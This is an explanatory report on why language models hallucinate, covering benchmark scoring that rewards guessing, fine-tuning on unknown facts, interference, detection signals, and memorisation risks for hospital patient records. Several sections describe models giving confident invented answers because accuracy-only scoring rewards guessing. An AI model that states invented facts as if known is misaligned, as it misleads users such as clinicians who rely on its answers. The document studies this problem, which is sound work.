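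Abstaining also prevents hallucinations on questions that do resemble the training data. The bound doesn't constrain a model that always abstains, or a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines the rest. Both are badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because they don't reproduce the distribution of the training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". In OpenAI's summary of the work, they also reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

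Adding abstentions to the pretraining text does not solve the problem by itself. The calibrated model in the supplement memorises every answer in its training data. For any other question, it abstains at the same rate as the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random. If people answer a certain kind of question 90% of the time, the model also answers unseen questions of that kind 90% of the time, even though its answers are random guesses.

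Developers usually try to fix hallucination after pretraining, and some methods train models to abstain when they lack the answer. This later training can worsen calibration. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. By inference, if a model trained to abstain is then fine-tuned on hospital files that always contain an answer, it could return to always giving one.

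Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that, under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, any model that can generate statements absent from its training data will almost certainly generate some false ones, even if it is not calibrated. If the model spreads its probability over many new statements, most of them are false. If it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for choosing the right ones.

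This depends on assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that the model receives no prompt. A discharge letter for a new patient contains unseen statements, but the model can base them on the patient's record when it is in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for errors in that situation, because a checker could compare the text with its source and reject mistakes. The false brachytherapy dates in the Erlangen letter therefore need another explanation, such as patterns the model learned from other letters.

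### Why guessing survives later training

Models that can abstain still guess, even after developers have trained them not to. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on how the field grades models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always a better strategy than abstaining. The same is true for a model that can search for information when its search fails.

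A review of ten influential benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but its instructions could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that makes a model more cautious can seem to make it worse.

Two OpenAI models illustrate this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

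Kalai and colleagues then tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a simple safeguard. Four leading models each answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether their own two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the system gave the first one. Otherwise, it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores in the paper.

| Model | Correct, without and with the safeguard | Wrong, without and with the safeguard |
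|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would reject it. Under scoring that deducted a point for each error, the safeguard raised every model's score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such penalties in the question itself, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. With the scoring rule stated, the safeguard helped at every penalty they tried. When the penalty was zero, however, they had changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so that gain came from a different technique.

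The experiment shows that accuracy scores can penalise caution. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models results from developers trying to raise those scores. Measuring that would require training otherwise similar models under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be.

The same incentive could arise if a hospital fine-tunes its own model and scores its answers by how closely their wording matches reference answers, as Kothari and Gupta did. If every reference answer is definite, "no record found" will score close to zero, while an invented diagnosis in the right style may score quite well.

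In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) offer a "structural rebuttal" of the idea that hallucination is a by-product of badly designed tests and that better benchmarks and rewards could remedy it. Kalai and colleagues do not attribute everything to tests, since the first half of their argument traces errors to pretraining. But their own results suggest that rewarding caution alone would not be enough. Even with the safeguard, between 9% and 20% of responses were wrong, because a model that gives the same false answer twice passes the check.

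## What does fine-tuning on new facts do to a model's other answers?

Fine-tuning a model on facts it did not already know can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Several researchers had suspected this before Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured it in a controlled experiment, reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They call the resulting errors hallucinations, but "factual forgetting" is more precise because the model once had the answer. Models can also invent answers to questions they never knew how to answer. The two problems may share a cause, and a hospital that fine-tunes on patient files could face both.

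### Sorting facts by what the model knew

Gekhman and colleagues worked with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They used closed-book questions from Wikidata, a public database, about things such as where a place is or what someone does for a living. To find out what the model already knew, they gave it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time, they recorded its most probable answer and 16 others sampled according to the model's probabilities. They then sorted the questions into four groups based on the 170 answers to each question.

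| Group | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes correct | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never correct, but some random picks were | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
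| Unknown | No correct answer at all | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

The correct answer to the last question is Hubbard County. Even before fine-tuning, the model gave incorrect answers that were roughly the right kind of place, including Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. Training ran for up to 50 passes through the data, by which point every copy answered all its training questions correctly. The test questions were about other facts, so a copy could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

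### Slow to learn, and costly once learned

The model learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Its accuracy on questions outside the training set peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, including the unknown examples barely reduced accuracy compared with leaving them out. Accuracy fell later, as the model learned the unknown examples.

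A simple formula describes the relationship fairly well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

In the formula, K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. If half the training set is known and half is unknown, a model that has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6% on the test. Once it has learned the unknown facts too, it should score 36.4%. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy.

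The damage was greatest in a copy that trained only on unknown facts.

| Test questions | Accuracy when training stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Highly known | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Maybe known | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| Weakly known | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | 0.6% | 3.2% |

The formula gives 28.6% for this case, so it slightly understates the worst result. A copy trained only on "maybe known" facts fell only from 43.6% to 43.2%, so long training alone was not the problem.

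Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but later studies have found the same effect in other settings. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced it in three newer models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. In the smallest, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy ended at 96%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites studies that found the effect in longer texts and in the more varied examples that developers use to teach models to follow instructions.

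The loss may be smaller with realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 ordinary instructions, some of which happened to contain facts. Its accuracy on facts it had known rose from 82% to 87%, then fell to just under 80%. The test had only 229 questions, so the net loss was about six answers.

Slow learning also means that a model can pick up the style of its training data without the facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 1,260 questions and answers about a programming library, then tested it on 39 names of functions and settings. The model correctly described 20 of the 23 self-explanatory names, such as "add_data", but only 3 of the 16 less obvious ones. When given descriptions of those three and asked for their names, it got none right.

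The finding of zero recall for uncommon names therefore rests on three items, all software rather than people. The results for self-explanatory names may be more informative. The model could name 9 of the 20 functions it had described, but picked the right one from a list of similar names only once. It had apparently been working out the descriptions from the names, but a diagnosis can't be worked out from a patient's name.

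### Three explanations for the forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues compare three reasons why learning one fact might damage another.

One explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model a habit of answering without a basis. Every fine-tuning example rewards a definite answer, even when the model has no basis for it, and the model may then carry the habit over to questions where it does have one. John Schulman suggested a version of this in a 2023 talk. Gekhman and colleagues also favoured this explanation, because performance fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training set. Training on the locations of obscure places, for instance, could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. The effect was smaller for these questions, with a coefficient for unknown facts of −3.0, compared with −8.3 for the kinds of question in the training set.

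Another possible explanation is limited capacity. If a model's storage is nearly full, new facts have to displace old ones. The number of old facts lost should then depend on how many new facts the model learns, regardless of their subject.

The remaining explanation is interference. Fine-tuning stores new facts by changing weights that old facts also depend on, so it should mainly damage old facts whose internal representations resemble those of the new ones.

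#### Invented towns and random labels

To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model that made-up places were in real countries. In one version, they built the names from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they gave each place a random label, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both versions used the same question wording and training settings, and the model learned every invented fact in both.

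Fine-tuning on a million places with name-like labels lowered the model's accuracy on facts it had known by 39 percentage points from its peak. With random labels, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points, regardless of the number of places. Replacing the real countries with made-up ones made little difference, so the drop depended much more on the places' names than on the answers.

If the forgetting came from a habit of answering without a basis, both versions should have done similar damage, since both rewarded the same number of such answers. If limited capacity were the cause, equal numbers of facts should also have led to similar losses.

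A rough calculation gives another reason to doubt the capacity explanation. Marek and colleagues estimate that models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, which would let this model hold at least 3 billion bits. Choosing among about 200 countries takes just under 8 bits, so a million such facts need about 8 million bits, or 0.3% of the total. Even if the model were full and had to make room for the names as well, it is hard to see how this would cause a 39-point drop.

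Kaplan and colleagues then varied the resemblance in steps by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place label with pieces of random labels. Each version had 10,000 invented facts. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representations of the invented places were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the two representations point in the same direction.

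| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence that resemblance matters, and it makes interference the most likely explanation for this kind of forgetting. It does not rule out a habit of guessing, because a habit could also spread by resemblance. A model that had learned to guess about unfamiliar towns might be more inclined to guess about Milan than one that had learned to guess about strings beginning with "Loc". The experiment also covered only one kind of fact, so it can't explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw worse answers to unrelated kinds of question.

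#### The memory formula

Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with a simplified memory, much like the one in Palit and colleagues' analysis. Each place *x* has a key k_x, which is the model's internal representation of it, and each country *y* has a direction u_y. The memory is a matrix W that links the keys to the directions of the right answers. The score of country *y* for place *x* is

s_y(x) = u_y · (W k_x)

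and the model answers with the country that scores highest.

Suppose the model now trains on a new fact, that place *j* is in country *a*. One training step changes the score of country *y* for an old place *h* by

η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × [k_j · k_h]

where η is the learning rate (the size of the step) and ū is the average of the country directions, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The first bracket determines which countries gain and lose, and the second is the overlap between the two keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises Greece's score for Milan too, in proportion to how much the model's representation of Milan resembles that of Bergadena.

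Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model scores Italy 3 points above Greece as Milan's country, and that each new fact about a Greek place raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.5 times the overlap. At an overlap of 0.7, each fact adds 0.35 points, so nine are enough to make the model place Milan in Greece. At an overlap of 0.1, it would take more than 60.

In practice the new places are in many different countries, so most of these changes cancel out. A random remainder builds up, and the chance of forgetting the old fact is approximately

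P(forget *h*) ≈ g( m_h / (η √(S_h / d)) )

Here m_h is the right answer's lead before fine-tuning, d is the number of representation dimensions, and g is a function that falls as its input rises. S_h is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. Doubling the overlap therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the number of new facts. Old facts with a big lead are safer, which fits another of Kaplan and colleagues' results, that "maybe known" facts lost about 21 points while highly known ones lost 13.

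The formula does not fit all the results if taken literally. At a similarity of 0.45, a million random labels give an S_h of at least 200,000, whereas 10,000 name-like places can't give more than 10,000. The random labels should then have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. Perhaps part of the measured similarity is common to all names and does no harm. The formula also treats the keys as fixed, although Kaplan and colleagues found that they shift during training. They offer it as a qualitative account, and it is safest for comparing types of name at the same number of facts.

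### Less attention to the name

After fine-tuning, a model can also retain stored facts but stop using them properly. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) studies a shortcut available in most factual questions. When asked for someone's occupation, a model can recall what it has stored about that person, or ignore the name and give a common occupation such as "actor".

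A proof for a one-layer model shows that training on a poorly stored fact can strengthen the shortcut of answering from the wording of a question rather than the name in it. Each training step shifts attention towards whichever part of the question better predicts the answer. If the model has stored little about a person, the words that ask for an occupation predict the answer better than the name does, so attention moves to those words. Every question about occupations contains them, so the shift affects answers about everyone, including people whose occupations the model has stored well. Well-stored facts can withstand a larger shift before the model gets them wrong.

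Ghosal and colleagues then tested this with two pretrained models. In one experiment, they used two training sets, one about well-known people and places and the other about obscure ones. Every answer in both sets was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". The test questions had other answers, so the shortcut would fail. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the well-known set and 37.4% after training on the obscure set, and the Llama model they examined attended less to names after training on the obscure set. All the training answers were true, so checking the fine-tuning data for accuracy would not have prevented the loss.

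Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a similar shift with artificial biographies. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught a pretrained model about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about 1,000 of those 2,000, except that the questions on one attribute were about the 1,000 people it had not learned about. For the other 1,000 people it had learned about, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Its accuracy on other attributes and on real public facts fell by less.

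The share of unknown facts in the training data mattered less than whether the data also included facts of the same kind that the model already knew. When it included none, a few unknown facts did much more damage. This is worrying for hospitals because a pretrained model presumably knows no private patient's diagnosis, which suggests that fine-tuning on patient files would resemble the more damaging condition.

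Dang and colleagues also found that the errors spread mainly through shared wording. Training on unknown facts in one reasoning task lowered accuracy by 17 to 19 points on similarly worded tasks, even when the meaning was different, but by only 6 to 7 points on differently worded tasks, even when the meaning was the same. This might explain the damage to unrelated questions in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, where many questions began in similar ways.

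It is less certain that lost attention causes the errors. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values, the model made fewer errors on the attribute with unknown facts and on public facts. But on the public facts, it made fewer errors even though attention to the names fell even further. Zucchet and colleagues saw hardly any change in attention when they fine-tuned their small model on new people, possibly because their fine-tuning data had the same format as their pretraining data.

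### One surprising fact in the wrong places

New facts can also leak into a model's answers about other subjects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind inserted single texts into a model's training and looked for effects on its other answers. One text stated that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also gave vermilion as a colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

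The researchers repeated this with 1,320 texts, each built around one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician". They measured how much more probable the keyword became in unrelated sentences of the same type, such as other sentences about colours. The best predictor of this increase was the keyword's probability in the original text before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand tended to become more probable in the unrelated sentences, while the others increased very little. Three exposures to a text were enough to produce this pattern.

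The leak was much weaker across types, so a text about a colour had little effect on answers about countries or jobs. The leak also differs from the interference in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, where the resemblance between names determined which old facts suffered. Vermilion spread to things that had nothing in common with joy except that a sentence asked for their colour. Sun and colleagues could not explain the mechanism. In one family of models, the keyword leaked more as the model memorised the text better, but two other families showed no such link.

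Nobody appears to have tested this on patient records. If the effect carries over, a model trained on records containing a rare diagnosis might suggest that disease for other patients, because the diagnosis is a surprising word. This would be particularly likely if a hospital's files repeat it in many letters about the same patient. The error would be much easier to notice than a wrong guess of high blood pressure, but also more alarming. Surprising text had much less of this effect when Sun and colleagues put it in the prompt instead of training on it, which is one reason to supply records by retrieval.

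### Questions about people the model never knew

Most of these experiments measure damage to facts the model had already learned. Kaplan and colleagues tested facts about real places, and Dang and colleagues tested biographies. A model in the habit of answering every question can still place Milan in Italy, because it has that fact stored. The random-label experiment is therefore evidence against habit as the cause of forgetting, but it provides little evidence about whether habit causes a model to invent answers about people it has not learned about.

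There are signs that fine-tuning on new facts leads a model to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answer. After fine-tuning on an even mix of known and unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues' model gave a definite answer to every test question, although it had known nothing useful about many of them. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence from a study of how models respond to questions beyond their knowledge.

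Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar example in the fine-tuning data, but can still reduce its loss by learning which answers are common among them. They call this a "blind guess" and define it as the single set of probabilities that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar examples when the model ignores the question. In ordinary fine-tuning, these probabilities are how often each answer occurs among those examples. A model that makes this guess would exactly match the no-knowledge baseline on them.

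Researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two different sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second set kept that even spread for familiar questions, but the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both resulting models did well on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's average predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C.

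With open questions, a model trained on the true answers gave more false answers as the questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions instead had the answer "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often. Spreading the same number of "I don't know" answers at random over the training set made the model abstain about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

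Training by reward had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options loses 1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, but abstained more when there was no penalty for doing so. Here, the scoring incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe was part of the model's training.

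These questions were about public knowledge, but they are closer to Maria Keller's case than the forgetting experiments are. Patient files consist almost entirely of unfamiliar examples with definite answers. If the software always picked the most probable answer, a model with no information about Keller would guess the most common diagnosis in the files, as it would for any other unfamiliar patient.

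This is a milder failure than the one Zucchet and colleagues observed, in which the model's loss on strangers rose above the baseline. The results may differ because a model begins with the blind guess and becomes overconfident only when it starts to memorise individual people, which Gekhman and colleagues found happens late in training. The averages Kang and colleagues report over many questions could also hide confident guesses that differ from one question to the next. No study seems to have followed the same model through both stages.

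### Patients with similar names

Patients' names are much more like "Bergadena" than like random labels, because they combine a limited stock of first names and surnames, many of which appear thousands of times in pretraining data. If interference works for people as it does for places, fine-tuning on a hospital's files should do the most damage to the model's answers about people with similar names, whether public figures or patients from an earlier round of fine-tuning. If a hospital updated its model every year, the model might begin to attribute new patients' conditions to old ones.

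For an unseen person, even a modest overlap could determine the model's answer, as in the earlier example of the four diagnoses, because there is no stored answer with a lead like the one that protects the right answer for Milan. In the extreme case, two patients have the same name, and the model may be unable to tell them apart unless the question includes another detail, such as a date of birth. All of this is inference, since Kaplan and colleagues did not ask about invented places that they had left out of training, and it is unknown how much a model's representations of patients' names overlap.

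The effect on general medical knowledge is harder to predict. Patient names don't look like drug names, so interference between names should leave facts about drugs mostly intact. But the results on shared wording and on unrelated kinds of question suggest that these facts could be affected, because a question about a patient's treatment and one about the standard treatment for a disease can use nearly the same words.

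Replacing names with random record numbers could protect what the model already knows about other people, since the random labels caused so little forgetting. But a record number the model has never seen looks much like the thousands it was trained on. A model that had learned to answer every question about those numbers would probably answer questions about the new one too.

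## Can an invented answer be told from a remembered one?

A hospital could try to detect invented answers as its model produces them. Engineers with access to the model can measure how confident it was, whether it gives the same answer when asked again, and whether a name activates features associated with familiar people. A clinician who sees only the text can't use these signals. The signals separate famous names from made-up ones quite well, but they are much worse at flagging false statements about familiar names and at distinguishing people whose records were in the training data from people whose records were not.

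### Confidence and repetition

One measure of confidence is the entropy of the model's probabilities p for the first token of its answer, −Σ p ln p. Entropy is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. In the earlier made-up example with four diagnoses, the model gave a stored patient's diabetes a probability of 0.95, and the entropy was about 0.26. For Maria Keller, who was not in the store, it gave diabetes 0.85, and the entropy was about 0.6. An even spread over four diagnoses would give 1.39.

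A hospital could block every answer with an entropy above 0.4. That would block the answer about Keller, but also correct answers about patients whose diagnoses the model had stored less firmly. It would still let through invented answers about strangers whose names resemble those of stored patients more closely than Keller's does. Both kinds of error are possible because the gap in confidence that Zucchet and colleagues measured is an average, which individual answers may not follow.

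The first token may also be a word such as "The" or "Ms", in which case its entropy reflects wording more than the diagnosis. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing whole answers. The software runs the same question through the model several times, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a second model groups answers with the same meaning. The score is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers. Five matching answers give 0, a four-to-one split gives 0.50, and five different answers give 1.61.

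This would have caught DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. But like the two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, it misses an invention that the model repeats every time. If the model gives Keller's supposed diabetes a probability of 0.85, all five answers will name diabetes 44% of the time (0.85⁵), and the invention will look consistent. Common diagnoses are probably the worst case, because a model tends to produce them when it has no other information.

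### Features that respond to familiar names

Other researchers look for signs of recognition inside the network. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) describes two earlier studies that found some. In one of them, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into simpler features. Some features responded to names the model recognised and others to names it didn't. When the researchers artificially activated the features for unrecognised names, the model refused to answer, so these features affect its behaviour.

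Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the circuits behind refusals. In their account, a model declines to answer by default, and "known answer" features switch the refusal off. If those features activate when the model lacks the fact, it can invent an answer. By inference, a familiar name could trigger this error if Keller shared her name with a well-known politician, or if her file was in the training data but the model had never stored her allergies.

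Brzezinka tested whether a much cruder measurement could pick up familiarity. It takes the activity a_i of every neuron in one layer at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, and converts it into shares:

p_i = a_i² / Σ a_j²

The inverse participation ratio is the sum of the squares of each neuron's share of the activity. It is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.25 if four neurons share it equally. The entropy of the shares measures much the same thing, but it rises as activity becomes more spread out. The idea was that recalling something stored would produce concentrated activity, while making something up would spread it out.

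The test used four Polish models in the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. They answered the question "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." about 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 that Brzezinka made up. The results below are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen made-up athlete as less familiar than a randomly chosen famous one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

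| Signal | Answers needed | AUROC, famous vs made-up athletes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first token | None | 0.68–0.83 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.71–0.83 |
| Concentration of neuron activity | None | 0.94–0.98 |
| Classifier trained on labelled examples | None | 0.99–1.00 |

The concentration scores are inflated because they come from whichever layer and measure worked best. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and again picked the best layer and measure, chance often produced scores of around 0.65 and occasionally more than 0.70. The real scores are well above that, and choosing the layer on half of the athletes and testing it on the other half still gave scores of 0.93 to 0.97. Choosing a layer this way requires labelled examples, so a hospital would need some too.

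The signal separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well (0.97 to 1.00), but it was much worse at separating obscure athletes from made-up ones (0.70 to 0.82). It therefore indicates whether a name is familiar to the model, but gives little information about whether the person exists.

### Familiar athletes, false achievements

The Bielik models often made false statements about athletes they recognised. Brzezinka counted an athlete as fully correct only if all five answers were right. By a strict standard, the models, from smallest to largest, got 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes fully correct. A more lenient standard, which tolerated omissions and cut-off sentences, gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. Small models typically identified the person correctly and then added something false, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

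Within this famous group, the concentration of activity hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It scored 0.68 to 0.78 in the comparisons with enough of both, about what chance can produce in so small a sample. The trained classifier scored 0.58 to 0.93, depending on the model and the standard of correctness.

Semantic entropy seems to do better here, with scores of 0.78 to 0.87 for the three larger models. But the comparison is uneven because those scores cover all 126 athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or made up. The models' answers about those athletes were presumably almost all wrong, so semantic entropy could score well just by detecting unfamiliar names.

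Although familiarity was easy to read from the models' activity, they almost never declined to answer or hedged. The 2,520 answers, 1,680 of them about obscure or made-up athletes, included two refusals, both from the largest model, and one hedged answer.

The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged models from declining to answer, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so. Under the same instruction, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 made-up athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. The two model families probably differ because of how developers trained them to respond, since both have the internal signal. Claude models did all the grading, so any gaps in their knowledge of Polish sport could have affected the counts.

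### Questions that invite an invented answer

Models invent answers to some kinds of question more than others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test called SyntHal from 15 kinds of question, such as which country a landmark is in or who runs a company. Each kind had 200 made-up subjects, so any definite answer was an invention. For example, a model said the fictitious Tedoso Hall was in the United States.

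Their hypothesis is that models invent more when a single rule links subjects to answers. To measure this for landmarks and countries, they recorded a model's internal representation s of each real landmark and o of its country. They then fitted one formula to three-quarters of the pairs:

ô = W s + b

On the remaining quarter, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, to measure how much closer ô was than s to the true country's representation. The improvement was about 0.94 for the landmark in their example and 0.92 for a star's constellation, but only 0.62 for a company's chief executive. A formula that turns any landmark into something like a country will also produce a country for a landmark that doesn't exist, but no such formula yields the name of a particular executive.

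The results fit this idea. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between how regular a relation was and how often the model invented an answer ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. With only 15 kinds of question, however, other differences between them could explain the correlation. Regular relations also tend to have fewer possible answers, which makes guessing easier. When Lu and colleagues adjusted for the effective number of answers alone, the association remained positive but was no longer statistically significant.

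For a hospital, the two explanations have mostly the same implications. None of the 15 relations was medical, but a question about a patient's blood group has only a handful of possible answers, so by inference models should invent answers to it more often than to a question about the name of her previous doctor. The resulting errors would also be harder to notice. When the models gave wrong answers about real subjects, more regular relations tended to produce more answers of the right type, such as a wrong country when the question asked for a country, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82.

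How often the models invented answers depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. In the main experiment, the researchers told the models to answer with a single short phrase, and most invented less without that instruction. When told to reply "I don't know" unless they knew the answer, most models invented nothing or almost nothing. The researchers tried this only on the made-up subjects, so it's unclear how many answerable questions the models would also have declined.

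### Predicting who was in the training data

Famous athletes appear in thousands of web pages, while an ordinary patient may appear in only a handful of letters. A hospital would need to distinguish that patient from someone who appears in none. Suslov's experiment, which trained a model on 1,000 fictional people but not on 1,000 others, is closer to this problem. Every name combined one of 40 first names with one of 50 surnames, so neither part alone could reveal much about whether the model had trained on that person. Real patients' names overlap in a similar way.

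A small classifier used the model's internal state at the end of each question to predict whether the question concerned people in the training data, people outside it, or one of each. These categories made up 40%, 40% and 20% of the test questions, so always predicting the same category would be right at most 40% of the time. The classifier was right 67% to 69% of the time.

Most of that success came from yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person was born in 1961. In one typical version, the classifier classified 81% of these correctly, but only 47% of the questions that asked the model to supply facts itself. Perhaps the extra detail in a yes-or-no question gives the classifier more information. The question about Maria Keller's diagnosis is the harder kind, since it asks the model to supply the fact.

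A second classifier also read the model's answer and labelled it "reliable", "questionable" or "no training evidence". It was right 74% to 75% of the time, compared with 55% for a classifier that used only the text of the question and answer. Suslov then changed the training to penalise labelling a bad answer as reliable. This raised the classifier's accuracy on factual questions about people outside the training data from 57% to 76%, but lowered it from 60% to 36% for people in the data.

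These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Suslov picked the best test results afterwards. They also come from a single small model, and accuracy over three categories isn't directly comparable with the Bielik study's AUROC scores. Still, it seems much harder to detect whether a particular ordinary person appeared in a model's training data than whether a celebrity did.

### False alarms

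Even a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones when few questions concern unseen people. Suppose a model receives 10,000 questions, 200 of them about unseen people. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 180 questions correctly and 980 wrongly.

| Question concerns | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen people | 180 | 20 | 200 |
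| People in the training data | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |

The detector misses 20 questions about strangers and blocks 980 valid ones. About one in six of its alarms is correct (180 of 1,160), and staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the detector. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.8%.

A 90% catch rate with 10% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965 if both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. Concentration scores reach AUROCs in this range when separating famous athletes from made-up ones, so matching that with ordinary patients would be a good result for a hospital.

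The share of questions about unseen people matters as much as the detector does. If half of the 10,000 questions were about unseen people, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, but it would miss 500 of those questions.

The table also assumes that the model answers correctly about everyone in the training data. If it got 5% of those 9,800 answers wrong, there would be 490 more false statements. A detector that responds only to familiarity would flag about a tenth of them and miss 441, far more than the 20 false statements about strangers that it misses.

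### What an outsider can see

Invented answers are harder to tell from remembered ones for someone who has only the model's output. Suppose the model writes that Maria Keller, aged 58, attended a clinic on 14 March with type 2 diabetes and early kidney disease. The passage would read the same whether it came from her own file, came from another patient's, or was put together from common phrases. A leak exposes true information about a patient. Attaching false information to someone's name can also harm that person, and it raises separate legal questions.

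The hospital can search its files for the passage. If nothing matches, the model probably invented it. A match is harder to interpret, because a guess can be right by chance, especially if it involves a common name or a common condition such as diabetes. The hospital can estimate how many matches are due to chance by giving the same prompts to a copy of the model that was not trained on the files. Only the matches beyond what that copy produces are evidence of memorisation.

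### Text from Yale patient files

This comparison gives fairly clear evidence of memorisation in the records that Li and colleagues used. The records covered 13,000 emergency patients admitted to hospital in the Yale New Haven Health System between 2014 and 2024. Li and colleagues fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 of these patients' records to list diagnoses from a description of the illness and laboratory results.

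To test for memorisation, the researchers gave a model the beginning of a training record and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted a record as memorised if the model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens exactly.

| Llama 3 model | Given 50 tokens | Given 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.00% | 7.24% |
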